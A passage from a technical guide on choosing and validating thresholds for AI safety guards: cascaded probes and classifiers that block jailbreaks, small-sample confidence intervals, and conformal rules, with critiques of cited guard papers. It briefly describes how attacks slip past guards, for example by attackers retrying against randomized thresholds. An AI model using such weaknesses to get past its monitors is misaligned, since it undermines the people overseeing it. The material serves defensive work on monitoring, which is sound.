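The escalation threshold should be low enough to send nearly every labelled harmful exchange to the second stage. The lowest score among 60 harmful exchanges is a poor guide to how low future attacks will score, so the developer should escalate as much traffic as the budget allows, even if a higher threshold would catch the labelled examples. If the budget covers escalating 10% of traffic, the developer should set the threshold at the score that 10% of ordinary traffic reaches. Finding that score requires no labels. The 60 harmful examples then serve as a check. If more than one or two fall below the threshold, the first stage is too weak or the budget is too small.

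Next, the developer fixes this threshold and runs the whole cascade on the labelled set. Every exchange that the first stage clears counts as allowed, whatever the final threshold. The developer then chooses the final threshold by one of the criteria in the previous section, such as the highest recall at a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

Choosing the final threshold using only the escalated exchanges would be a mistake. In the example, the second stage flags 4 of the 24 benign exchanges it receives, or 17%. Lowering that figure to 1% would mean a false-positive rate of 0.06% on all traffic, and the guard would miss many more attacks.

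Setting the final threshold as if the second stage ran alone is safer, but the threshold can end up higher than necessary. A first stage that only clears or escalates can't add false alarms, so the cascade stays within the limit. But suppose the probe had cleared two of the four benign exchanges that the full guard flags. The cascade would then raise only two false alarms, and the developer could lower the final threshold until the cascade raised four, perhaps catching more attacks.

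Testing the whole cascade also exposes faults in the connections between stages. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked, and they recommend testing the system end to end. The developer needs to set the final threshold again after any change to the first stage, because a different mix of exchanges will reach the second stage.

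### Searching for both thresholds at once

A joint search tries combinations of thresholds and keeps the best one. It can find combinations that the step-by-step method misses. For example, raising the escalation threshold slightly might halve the compute, and lowering the final threshold might then recover the lost recall.

The drawback of a joint search is that it is more likely to overfit, which here means choosing thresholds that suit the labelled examples by chance. With 50 possible positions for each of two thresholds, the step-by-step method compares 100 settings and a joint search compares 2,500. The more settings a developer compares, the more likely it is that the best result is partly due to chance. Suppose ten settings all have a true recall of 88%. If their results on 60 harmful examples were independent, the best of the ten would appear to have a recall of about 94%. Real settings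 give the same result on most examples, so the exaggeration is smaller, though still present.

Kramár and colleagues had more data for their joint search. Their validation set contained 483 short attacks and 8,283 ordinary prompts. The search starts from a cascade that sends every prompt to Gemini, then looks for the prompts that the probe can handle at the smallest cost in accuracy:

1. Sort the prompts by probe score.
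2. For every number k, calculate how much the weighted error would rise if the probe cleared the k lowest-scoring prompts by itself.
3. Do the same for blocking the k highest-scoring prompts.
4. Starting from the two ends, repeatedly hand the probe whichever group of prompts adds the least error per Gemini call saved.

The method works because a decision at one end of the list doesn't affect the other end, so the two increases in error add up. An increase can be negative, since the probe is sometimes right when Gemini is wrong. The search produces a curve that shows the lowest error for each level of cost. If the second stage also had an adjustable threshold, the developer would have to repeat the search for each setting of it.

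The guard can reach some points on the curve only by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. The researchers warn that attackers could exploit this by retrying until they get a favourable answer. The point with the lowest error never requires a random choice.

In their tests, a cascade that sent fewer than 10% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. They also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost, which implies sending only about 2% of prompts to Flash, since the probe costs almost nothing. They say the cascade with the lowest error sent 8% of prompts to Flash in one place and about 3% in another.

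Sending more prompts to Gemini beyond that point increased the error, so escalating more isn't always safer. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage didn't help either, as Flash did better at every cost level.

The evidence that the cascade saves money is much stronger than the evidence that it makes fewer errors. The error bars are wide and overlap at most points on the curve. The researchers also plotted the curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, which favours the cascade because Flash alone has no threshold to adjust. They argue that this did little harm because they varied only one parameter, although each point on the curve represents a pair of thresholds.

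### Cascades on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues built four guards for Claude. The first was their own version of the older Anthropic design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The second was a single classifier that read each answer together with its prompt. The third was a cascade that put a smaller classifier, using a third of the compute, in front of an updated version of the second guard's classifier. The fourth was a cascade with a probe as its first stage.

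For the third guard, the researchers set each stage's threshold separately. They set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone. They set the first stage to flag the vast majority of exchanges in their internal red-teaming data, collected from people trying to break the system. With that threshold, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

The first stage accounted for about 77% of this guard's compute. If the second stage uses one unit of compute per exchange, running it on a tenth of traffic uses 0.10 units on average, while the first stage uses 0.33 units on every exchange. Escalating nothing would have saved only 23%, so a large saving required a first stage that used less compute. With a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the average drops from 0.43 units to 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report.

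When the fourth guard escalates an exchange, it keeps the probe's evidence by averaging the two logits, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that the final threshold is a logit of 2. If the probe logit is 0, the guard blocks the exchange only when the classifier logit is at least about 4.4. If the probe logit is 3, a classifier logit of about 0.8 is enough. A high probe score therefore makes blocking more likely without a separate upper threshold. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on video moderation, describes a system that also passes the first stage's probabilities to the second stage, which uses them in its reasoning.

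Cunningham and colleagues don't explain how they set the fourth guard's thresholds. The guard refused about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. The table compares the four guards. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Guard | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusal rate on live traffic |
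|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Staging was only partly responsible for the drop in compute. The third guard used 5.4 times less compute than the second, and the updated classifier alone reduced the system's compute by a factor of three.

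The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the cascades. Testers who made 198,000 attempts would find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time at the third guard's rate, and about 12% of the time even at the first guard's rate. The company also changed the rewards and some of the test questions between campaigns. Experts working outside the reward programme found attacks on the third guard that worked across the questions, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

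The final guard refused slightly more than the two before it. In the example's traffic, it would refuse 500 requests a day, compared with 360 for the earlier cascade. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before staging. All these figures are the company's own. The last one comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a guard scores live traffic without acting on it.

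### Escalating uncertain cases

Many cascades escalate an exchange when the first stage is uncertain, meaning that it outputs a probability near 0.5. Like referral to human reviewers, this requires calibrated probabilities. An overconfident first stage outputs few probabilities near 0.5, so it escalates too few difficult exchanges.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this approach with 18 guard models on ten benchmarks. The models' ECEs ranged from 6% to 28%. Isotonic regression, Platt scaling or temperature scaling brought them below 2.5% in most cases. A calibrated cascade from a model with 2 billion parameters to one with 8 billion came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cost 55% less. If the smaller model costs a quarter as much as the larger one, that saving means the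 cascade escalated about 20% of the texts.

With the example's traffic, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy would mean about 10,000 more errors a day. Calibration matters less if the developer sets both first-stage thresholds directly from labelled data, because the scores then only need to rank inputs well.

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026, preprint) measured how the width of the uncertain band affects a guard for Chinese legal and compliance questions. A fast classifier decides if its confidence in either verdict reaches a threshold. Otherwise, a language model with 322 million parameters decides. At a threshold of 0.70, the classifier clears a question if the probability of harm is at most 0.30 and blocks it if the probability is at least 0.70. The table shows results on 635 test questions, of which 238 were benign.

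| Confidence threshold | Share escalated | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 2.52% | 97.17% |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 2.52% | 97.32% |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 0% | 98.58% |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 0% | 98.58% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0.42% | 98.90% |

Chen had used separate validation data to choose a threshold of 0.70 for live use, under a rule that penalises false positives more heavily than misses. At that threshold, the guard raised six false alarms on the test questions, as many as the fast classifier alone, probably because the classifier's confidence was too high for those questions to be escalated. A threshold of 0.80 removed all six false alarms but escalated four times as many questions.

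In a live test at a threshold of 0.70, the guard escalated 7 of 130 questions and raised no false alarms on the 48 benign ones. This is consistent with the earlier false-positive rate of 2.52%, because a guard with that rate would raise no false alarms on 48 benign questions about 29% of the time.

The live test also gives a reason to measure the first stage's running time before building a cascade. The fast classifier took 38.9 milliseconds on average, longer than the 21.8 milliseconds the larger model took to compute its answer. Sending a question to the larger model's processor took another 28.8 milliseconds, so each question would have taken about 50.6 milliseconds without the first stage. The cascade took 41.6 milliseconds overall, a saving of only 18%.

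## What a small labelled set can show

A developer who tests a guard on 460 labelled exchanges gets precise-looking results, such as a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Another 460 exchanges would give different results. The results also tend to overstate the guard's performance if the developer used the same exchanges to choose the threshold.

### How far off the measured rates can be

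At a threshold of 0.70, the example's guard catches 54 of the 60 harmful exchanges. The 95% exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval gives the range of true recalls that fit this result, which is 79.5% to 96.2%. If the true recall were 79.5%, the guard would catch 54 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 96.2%, the guard would catch 54 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The guard could therefore be missing from 4 to 20 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges.

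For k exchanges caught out of n, the limits are

lower limit = 2.5% point of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution

upper limit = 97.5% point of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution

Most spreadsheets can calculate both. *Ensemble Threshold Calibration for Stable Sensitivity Control* (Daras, 2025) also uses two alternatives, the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals. The Wilson interval here is 80% to 95%, so the choice of formula matters little. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many harmful examples.

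The guard also flags 4 of the 400 benign exchanges, so the interval for its false-positive rate is 0.27% to 2.5%. On the example's traffic, that means 2,700 to 25,000 false alarms a day. Even if we knew that recall was 90%, precision could be from 0.35% to 3.2%.

If the guard flags none of the 400 benign exchanges, its false-positive rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms among n benign exchanges is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 400 exchanges, the bound is 0.75%, or 7,500 false alarms a day. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 benign exchanges without a single false alarm. The rule also applies to misses. A guard that caught all 60 harmful exchanges could still be missing 5%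 of attacks.

These intervals assume that the labelled exchanges are independent random draws from the traffic the guard will face. If the 60 harmful exchanges were 20 jailbreaks with three slightly different wordings each, the guard would tend to catch or miss all three together. The effective sample size would then be closer to 20, and catching 18 of 20 gives an interval of 68% to 99%.

### Choosing and measuring on the same examples

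Suppose the developer wants the highest recall at a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The threshold can go down until it is just above the fifth-highest benign score, so that exactly 4 of the 400 benign exchanges reach it. The measured rate is then 1% by construction. But on average, 5/401 of all benign exchanges score above the fifth-highest of 400, so the expected true rate is 1.25%. That is an extra 2,500 false alarms a day, and the chance that the true rate exceeds the 1% cap is 63%. (Some rules add a margin to guarantee the rate, as the next section explains.)

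The same thing happens with a floor on recall. If the developer picks the highest threshold that still catches 54 of the 60 (90%), the expected true recall is 54/61, or 88.5%. The way the developer chose the threshold therefore determines which of the two rates looks better than it is.

| How the developer chooses the threshold | False-positive rate on the same set | Recall on the same set |
|---|---|---|
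| Cap of 1% on false positives | too low (1% measured, 1.25% expected) | unbiased |
| Floor of 90% on recall | unbiased | too high (90% measured, 88.5% expected) |
| Youden's index, F1 or total cost | usually too low | usually too high |

With a cap, the recall estimate is unbiased because only benign scores determine the threshold. It becomes biased if the developer used the harmful exchanges earlier, for example to fit the weights.

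In 2008, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues warned in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff* that choosing a cut-off from the data can make a diagnostic test look too accurate, and they evaluated the size of the bias. A calculation for a simple case shows that the bias shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the scores of ill and healthy people follow two normal curves, and the best cut-off has a true recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 16%. If researchers choose the cut-off by Youden's index from 20 ill and 20 healthy people, recall will appear to be about 90% and the false-positive rate about 10%. With 100 of each, the rates will appear to be about 86% and 14%.

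The cut-off also varies from sample to sample. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates* (2021) simulated studies of a questionnaire for postnatal depression, with 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. The cut-off with the highest Youden's index ranged from 5 to 17 points in samples of 100 people, and from 6 to 16 in samples of 200. These ranges include the most extreme of the 1,000 samples, so a typical study's cut-off would be closer to the right value.

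A good ranking doesn't prevent this. *FAME* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on finding faults in supercomputer logs, reports five runs at each labelling budget, each with different labelled lines and random starting values. The AUROC was at least 99% in every run, but at one budget the standard deviation of F1 was 3.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this variation to the thresholds, which they set on a small part of the labelled lines. Their main results also come from the best of the five runs, which is another way of choosing and measuring on the same data.

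Every other quantity that a developer fits to the labelled set can add to the optimism. Fitted weights and extra thresholds add to it because they partly fit chance features of these 60 harmful exchanges. A Platt map doesn't inflate recall, but its calibration error will look too small on the exchanges used to fit it. A developer who uses logistic regression on three sources, a separate Platt map and two thresholds has to fit eight numbers with 60 harmful exchanges.

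### Splitting a few hundred labels

The simplest remedy is to fit everything on one part of the labelled set and test on the rest. The resulting estimates are unbiased but imprecise. If the developer keeps half the harmful exchanges for testing and the guard catches 27 of 30, the interval for recall is 73% to 98%. The weights and thresholds also get worse, because they are fitted on only the other 30 harmful exchanges.

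The cross-validation described earlier for the calibration map can also test the whole guard. In each of five rounds, the developer fits the weights, the map and the thresholds on 48 harmful and 320 benign exchanges, then counts the errors on the other 12 and 80. Adding up the errors from the five rounds gives a result for all 460 exchanges. The developer has to choose the threshold inside each round. If they collect the out-of-fold scores first and then pick one threshold for all of them, the measured error rates will be optimistic, because the threshold is tested on the same exchanges used to choose it.

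The final guard is then fitted on all 460 exchanges, so cross-validation measures the method of building the guard, not that exact guard. The binomial interval is only approximate because the five fits share most of their data. If the five thresholds range from 0.55 to 0.85, the data don't determine the threshold well.

The bootstrap imitates collecting new data. The developer draws 60 harmful and 400 benign exchanges at random from the labelled set, allowing repeats, and fits the whole guard again. The refitted guard usually performs better on the resample than on the original set. The average difference over several hundred resamples estimates the optimism in the original result, and the developer subtracts it. The bootstrap also shows how much the threshold varies between resamples. Daras used 200 resamples in this way to give steadier threshold rules more weight.

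The bootstrap is unreliable for rare errors, however, because it only resamples scores already in the labelled set. If a fixed threshold flags none of the 400 benign exchanges, it also flags none in any resample, and the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%. The exact bound of 0.75% is much more realistic.

For a set the size of the one in the example, cross-validation is the best choice when the developer uses the harmful exchanges to fit weights or choose thresholds. The bootstrap is also useful for checking how stable the threshold is. A separate test set becomes practical with several hundred harmful exchanges.

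All these methods fail if near-duplicates end up on both sides of a split. A jailbreak template with "explosives" in one copy and "nerve gas" in another is nearly the same prompt, so the second copy barely tests a guard fitted on the first. The developer should group exchanges by template, conversation and author, keep each group in one part of the split, and resample whole groups in the bootstrap. Cunningham and colleagues tested their ensembles only on attackers whose exchanges had not been used to train the classifiers.

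### NEXUS and GuardNet

Two preprints from 2026 set thresholds on labelled sets even smaller than the example's. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks an AI agent's plan before the agent uses any tools. Nine fixed rules and a search for sensitive content in the plan do most of the detecting. A logistic regression then gives the plan a risk score, which Platt scaling converts to a probability. If the plan breaks exactly one critical rule, NEXUS blocks it when the probability is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. If the plan breaks no rule, a second threshold of 0.70 determines whether NEXUS asks for confirmation.

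The researchers fitted the Platt map on 60 plans, of which probably only about 12 were safe. They report using 300 plans for training (including those 60), 63 for choosing the thresholds and 128 for testing. That totals 491, but the dataset has only 428 plans, so the 63 must overlap with the training or test plans.

Several figures suggest that the validation plans overlap with the test plans. In the threshold search, which the paper describes as using the validation plans, NEXUS catches 94.2% of unsafe plans and chooses the right one of its four actions at most 64.1% of the time. Both figures are identical to the test results. The paper also argues that no test data leaked into the choice of thresholds, because the pair that did best in validation, 0.30 and 0.10, had a test accuracy of 65.1%, slightly below the 66.7% for 0.75 and 0.70. Those accuracies correspond to 41 and 42 plans out of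 63, and no whole number out of 128 gives either percentage.

The two pairs of thresholds therefore differ by one plan. The interval for 42 out of 63 is about 54% to 78%, so the data can't show which pair is better. The choice of pair hardly affects how many unsafe plans NEXUS catches, because the rules catch the same share at every pair of thresholds tried. It mostly determines whether NEXUS blocks a plan or asks the user.

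In the test, NEXUS caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans and flagged 1 of 25 safe ones. The exact confidence intervals are 88% to 98% for recall and 0.1% to 20% for the false-positive rate. Even these are probably too narrow, because templates generated 420 of the 428 plans and the split didn't keep similar plans together. On a separate set of 200 plans built to exclude near-duplicates, NEXUS flagged 16 of 35 safe plans. That set was also designed to be difficult, so duplication doesn't explain the whole difference.

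The calibration results are also inconsistent. At a threshold of 0.70, the calibrated risk score alone missed 64 of the 103 unsafe test plans. Each missed plan scored below 0.70, so its squared error is more than 0.09, and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors over all 128 plans, must be above 0.045. The paper reports 0.041, so the two results can't come from the same scores and labels.

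*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) averages the probabilities of three small neural networks that detect prompt injections and jailbreaks. On 50 test prompts written by a language model, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 increased F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. The paper says in one place that the threshold came from a validation set, and in another that the F1 scores are the highest found by trying different thresholds on these 50 prompts. It also warns that tuning a threshold on the final test set makes results look too good.

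The F1 scores for the different versions are consistent with a test set of 20 attacks and 30 benign prompts. If that was the test set, an F1 of 0.92 means that GuardNet caught 18 attacks and raised one false alarm. (The paper gives a false-positive rate of 10%, which would be three false alarms, but three wouldn't produce this F1.) At a threshold of 0.50, it must have caught 18 to 20 attacks and raised 9 to 12 false alarms.

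| | Result at a threshold of 0.65 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68% to 99% |
| False-positive rate | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 0.1% to 17% |

The drop in false alarms is too large to be due to chance, so a threshold of 0.50 was clearly too low for these prompts. But the 50 prompts aren't enough to establish that 0.65 is the best value, and the measured F1 is probably too high. The researchers also compared at least eight versions of GuardNet on the same prompts, each at its own best threshold.

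GuardNet's highest F1 on 200 prompts from a public benchmark was 0.714, at a threshold of 0.80. Neves and colleagues call this a blind test, but they again chose the best threshold by searching the test set. GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful prompts and flagged 53% of the benign ones. These figures are consistent with a set in which half the prompts are harmful. Flagging every prompt in such a set would give an F1 of 0.667.

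### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

Because almost all traffic is benign, the developer can control false positives without labels by setting the threshold so that it flags 0.1% of a day's million exchanges. Random variation in a count of 1,000 flags is small, so the flag rate is accurate to within about 0.006 percentage points. The 400 labelled benign exchanges are too few to estimate the rate that accurately.

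If the developer also uses equal weights, no harmful exchange has influenced the guard, so the developer can use all 60 to measure recall. If the guard catches 54 of them, the interval of 80% to 96% needs no correction for optimism. For the example's guard, this is better than splitting the labels in any way, as long as the sources are similar enough in strength for equal weights to work.

This method treats every flagged exchange as benign. At a threshold of 0.90, the guard flags about 1,000 benign exchanges and 70 harmful ones a day, so the flag rate overstates the false-positive rate by only 7%. At 0.97, it flags 100 benign exchanges and 45 harmful ones, so the overstatement is 45%. A developer who aimed for 100 flags a day in total would set the threshold too high and miss attacks unnecessarily. The error can't exceed the base rate, so it matters only when the target is close to the base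 rate or attacks are unusually frequent. If one attacker sent 5,000 jailbreaks on the day of the measurement, most of the flags could be harmful. Checking a few hundred flagged exchanges by hand would reveal this.

The traffic must also resemble what the guard will see later. Cunningham and colleagues set guard thresholds at a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, but those guards refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of Claude's own traffic. The thresholds from public data were therefore too high, leaving the refusal rate below the 0.1% limit by a factor of up to about three. Users saw fewer refusals, but lower thresholds would have caught more attacks within the same limit.

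### Labelling near the threshold

Most randomly chosen exchanges are obviously benign, so labelling them reveals little about where the threshold should be. The developer can instead divide the traffic into bands by score and label the same number of exchanges from each. Each label then needs a weight equal to the number of exchanges in its band divided by the number labelled in that band. The table shows this for a day's traffic and 200 labels per band.

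| Score | Exchanges | Harmful exchanges | Weight of each label | Harmful exchanges expected among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and above | 1,070 | 70 | 5.4 | 13 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 9,020 | 20 | 45 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 40,005 | 5 | 200 | 0.03 |
| Below 0.50 | 949,905 | 5 | 4,750 | 0.001 |

The top band gives a useful estimate of precision. The next band shows the effect of lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70. Even there, only one exchange in 450 is harmful, so the developer would have to label about 2,000 to find four or five. Below 0.50, the labels would almost certainly include no harmful exchanges. If one appeared, its weight would make it count as 4,750 misses, and the estimated recall at a threshold of 0.70 would drop from about 90% to 2%.

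The method is valid only if every exchange has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A developer who labels only the exchanges near the threshold assumes that there are no misses at lower scores.

Daras sampled by score in this way to match objects on different maps. On one dataset, the target was to find 70% of true matches. Recall had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between runs with random sampling and a Wilson limit, compared with 0.5 points with the full method. On another dataset, recall was steady to within 0.5 points with both methods. The full method also averaged several threshold rules, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the sampling. It used 250,000 sampled pairs, and about a fifth of all candidate pairs were true matches, so the evidence doesn't apply to a guard with a base rate of one in 10,000.

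### Correcting labels made by a model

A stronger language model can label thousands of exchanges cheaply, but its mistakes are systematic, so more labels don't average them out. A random sample checked by people can correct for them:

corrected share = share the model calls harmful + average of (human label − model label) in the checked sample

Suppose the guard's threshold is 0.90 and the developer wants to know the precision of its flags. In ten days the guard flags 10,700 exchanges, and the model labels 8% of them harmful. People check a random 400 of these, of which the model labels 32 harmful. People agree on 24 of the 32 and find 2 more that the model missed, so they label 26 harmful. With harmful labelled 1 and benign 0, the average difference between the human and model labels is (26 − 32)/400, or −1.5 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 8% gives a corrected precision of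 6.5%.

The corrected estimate of 6.5% has an uncertainty of about ±1.6 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would also give 6.5%, but with an uncertainty of ±2.4 points, and reaching ±1.6 would take nearly 900 human labels. The model's labels alone would give 8% with an apparent uncertainty of only ±0.5 points, a range that excludes the right answer. How much the model helps depends on how often its labels differ from the human ones. If they differed on most of the harmful exchanges, the corrected estimate would be as uncertain as one from the human labels alone.

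The checked sample has to be drawn at random from the same pool of exchanges. If people review only the cases where the model was unsure, the correction leaves out its confident mistakes. The human labels also have to be right, because the formula treats every disagreement as the model's error.

The correction is much less useful for recall, which depends on rare misses among the exchanges the guard allowed. Of the 990,000 exchanges the guard allows each day at a threshold of 0.70, only 10 are harmful. If the guard misses a new jailbreak, the labelling model may miss it too, especially if the two were trained on similar data. A random check of 400 allowed exchanges would almost certainly contain none of these attacks, so the correction would be zero and the estimated recall would still be too high.

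## Threshold rules with statistical guarantees, and when they stop holding

A threshold that barely meets the 1% cap on the labelled set will break it on live traffic more often than not. Some rules make this less likely by leaving a margin, whose size depends on the kind of guarantee.

Suppose 1,000 developers each draw their own 400 benign exchanges and apply the same rule. If the rule has a high-probability guarantee at 95%, at most about 50 of them will have a true false-positive rate above 1%. If it has only an average guarantee, the 1,000 rates will average 1% or less, but hundreds of them could still be above 1%.

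| Benign exchanges above the threshold, out of 400 | True false-positive rate, on average | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 0.75% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.998% | 43% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 63% |

A high-probability rule at 95% therefore allows no labelled benign exchange above the threshold, and an average rule allows three.

### The order-statistic rule

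*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) proposes a threshold rule that works with any score and keeps the chance of exceeding a false positive cap α to at most a chosen tolerance δ. The rule needs the scores of n benign examples that were not used to fit the guard.

1. Sort the n benign scores from lowest to highest.
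2. For each position k, calculate v(k), the chance that a threshold at the k-th score breaks the cap.
3. Take the lowest position where v(k) is at most δ, and flag only exchanges that score higher than the benign score there.

The formula is

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. It follows from a simple observation. With a 1% cap, the threshold is too low only if it lies below the score that exactly 1% of benign traffic exceeds. At least k of the labelled scores must then lie below that point too, and each one does so with a probability of 99%.

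With 400 benign scores, v(400) is 0.99^400, or 1.8%, and v(399) is 9.0%. Only the highest benign score will do.

Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each, with a 5% cap. Plain tuning, which accepts any threshold with a measured rate of 5% or less, kept the true rate within the cap in only about half of the data sets. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, because it leaves no margin for error in its estimate of the rate.

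The margin lowers recall, because the true false-positive rate averages only a quarter of what the cap allows. The rate also depends on a single exchange, so it varies widely between labelled sets. In 90% of them it would fall between 0.013% and 0.75%, which in the example gives a recall between just under 50% and nearly 90%. One harmful exchange mislabelled as benign could raise the threshold to 0.99.

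With too few labels, even the highest benign score is not a safe threshold. It breaks the cap with probability (1 − α)^n, so the developer needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

as Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, point out. At 95% confidence, that is 59 benign labels for a 5% cap, 299 for a 1% cap and 2,995 for a 0.1% cap. Allowing one benign exchange above the threshold at a 1% cap takes 473.

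For false positives, the developer can avoid this shortage by applying the rule to unlabelled traffic. With a million exchanges from one day and a 1% cap, the rule allows about 9,800 flags, close to the 10,000 that would be exactly 1%. Any harmful exchanges in the traffic only make the threshold stricter.

### Conformal thresholds and conformal risk control

Conformal prediction compares a new exchange with the labelled benign ones:

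p-value = (1 + number of benign scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The guard flags the exchange if the p-value is at most α. A new benign exchange is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in a ranking with the 400 labelled benign ones, so a guard that flags the top four places flags a new benign exchange with probability 4/401, just under 1%. Three of the labelled benign exchanges are then above the threshold.

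Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of error. Its inputs are n labelled examples, a cap and a loss between 0 and 1 that can only rise or only fall as the threshold moves. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a workshop paper, give the steps:

1. For each threshold, calculate the average loss on the n examples.
2. Keep the thresholds for which (n × average loss + 1) / (n + 1) is at most the cap.
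3. Choose the one that flags the most, or the fewest if the cap is on misses.

The added 1 treats the next example as a certain error. For false positives, the loss is 1 when the guard flags a benign exchange, and the result is again three. The guarantee holds only on average across labelled sets, so the rule needs just 19 benign labels for a 5% cap, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. In the example, the true rate would exceed the cap for 43% of labelled sets.

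Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested conformal thresholds for detecting phishing and spam, using 39,935 emails and three detectors. They fine-tuned one detector, the small language model BERT, for the task. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, gave probabilities without task-specific training. The researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and tuned the plain thresholds on a validation set and the conformal ones on 2,000 other legitimate emails.

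| Detector | False-positive rate, plain | False-positive rate, conformal | Recall, plain | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds met the target for all three detectors, but the guarantee covers only false positives. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o for this job because of its low recall.

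Tied scores are a likelier explanation than random variation for why Claude's plain threshold produced four times the permitted false alarm rate. Claude used only 11 different scores, so the plain method may have flagged a whole block of emails with the same score. Random variation can't explain the excess, because the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, and a true rate of 4% would mean about 68 false alarms when the target allows 17. If ties were the cause, handling them better would have achieved much of the improvement without a conformal rule.

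The researchers also varied the number of legitimate emails used to set BERT's threshold. With 100 emails, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some thresholds produced rates above the target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points, and the researchers recommend using at least that many.

An average guarantee also depends on what the average includes. In the preprint *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply conformal risk control to an AI agent that operates a phone. Their loss is 1 when the guard lets a harmful action through, and they average it over all the actions the agent proposes. They write that a 1% limit keeps harmful actions to 1% of those carried out, but if the guard stops half of all actions, harmful ones could be 2% of the rest. In the example, only 0.01% of exchanges are harmful, so having no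 guard at all would satisfy a 1% limit on this loss. To limit misses, the developer has to average over harmful exchanges alone.

### Learn-Then-Test

A developer can use Learn-Then-Test to set both thresholds in a cascade, or to cap false positives and misses at the same time. *ShiftGuard*, a preprint (Gogulapati, 2026), describes the method as treating the choice of a rule as multiple hypothesis testing. The developer supplies labelled examples, a cap, a tolerance δ and a list of settings written before looking at the labels. A setting can be one threshold or a combination of several.

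1. For each setting, start from the hypothesis that its true error rate exceeds the cap.
2. Calculate the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the cap.
3. Reject the hypothesis if this chance is small enough, after a correction for the number of settings tested.
4. Return all the settings that pass, or none.

With a 95% guarantee, there is at most a 5% chance that one or more of the returned settings breaks the cap, so the developer can choose the one with the highest recall.

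The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of settings. With 400 benign exchanges and a 1% cap, even a threshold with no false alarms has a probability of 1.8% in step 2. If there were three candidate thresholds, each would need 1.7% or less, so none could pass. For the 2,500 pairs of thresholds in the cascade example, even a pair with no false alarms would need at least 1,077 benign exchanges to pass.

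Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division by testing each threshold at the full 5%. The developer orders the thresholds beforehand, from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first failure. The preprint *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this method with 200 thresholds. In the example, the method would end at the lowest listed threshold that none of the 400 benign exchanges reaches, nearly the same answer as the order-statistic rule gives. The method is harder to use with a cascade, because pairs of thresholds have no single order from strict to lenient.

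### A cap on misses

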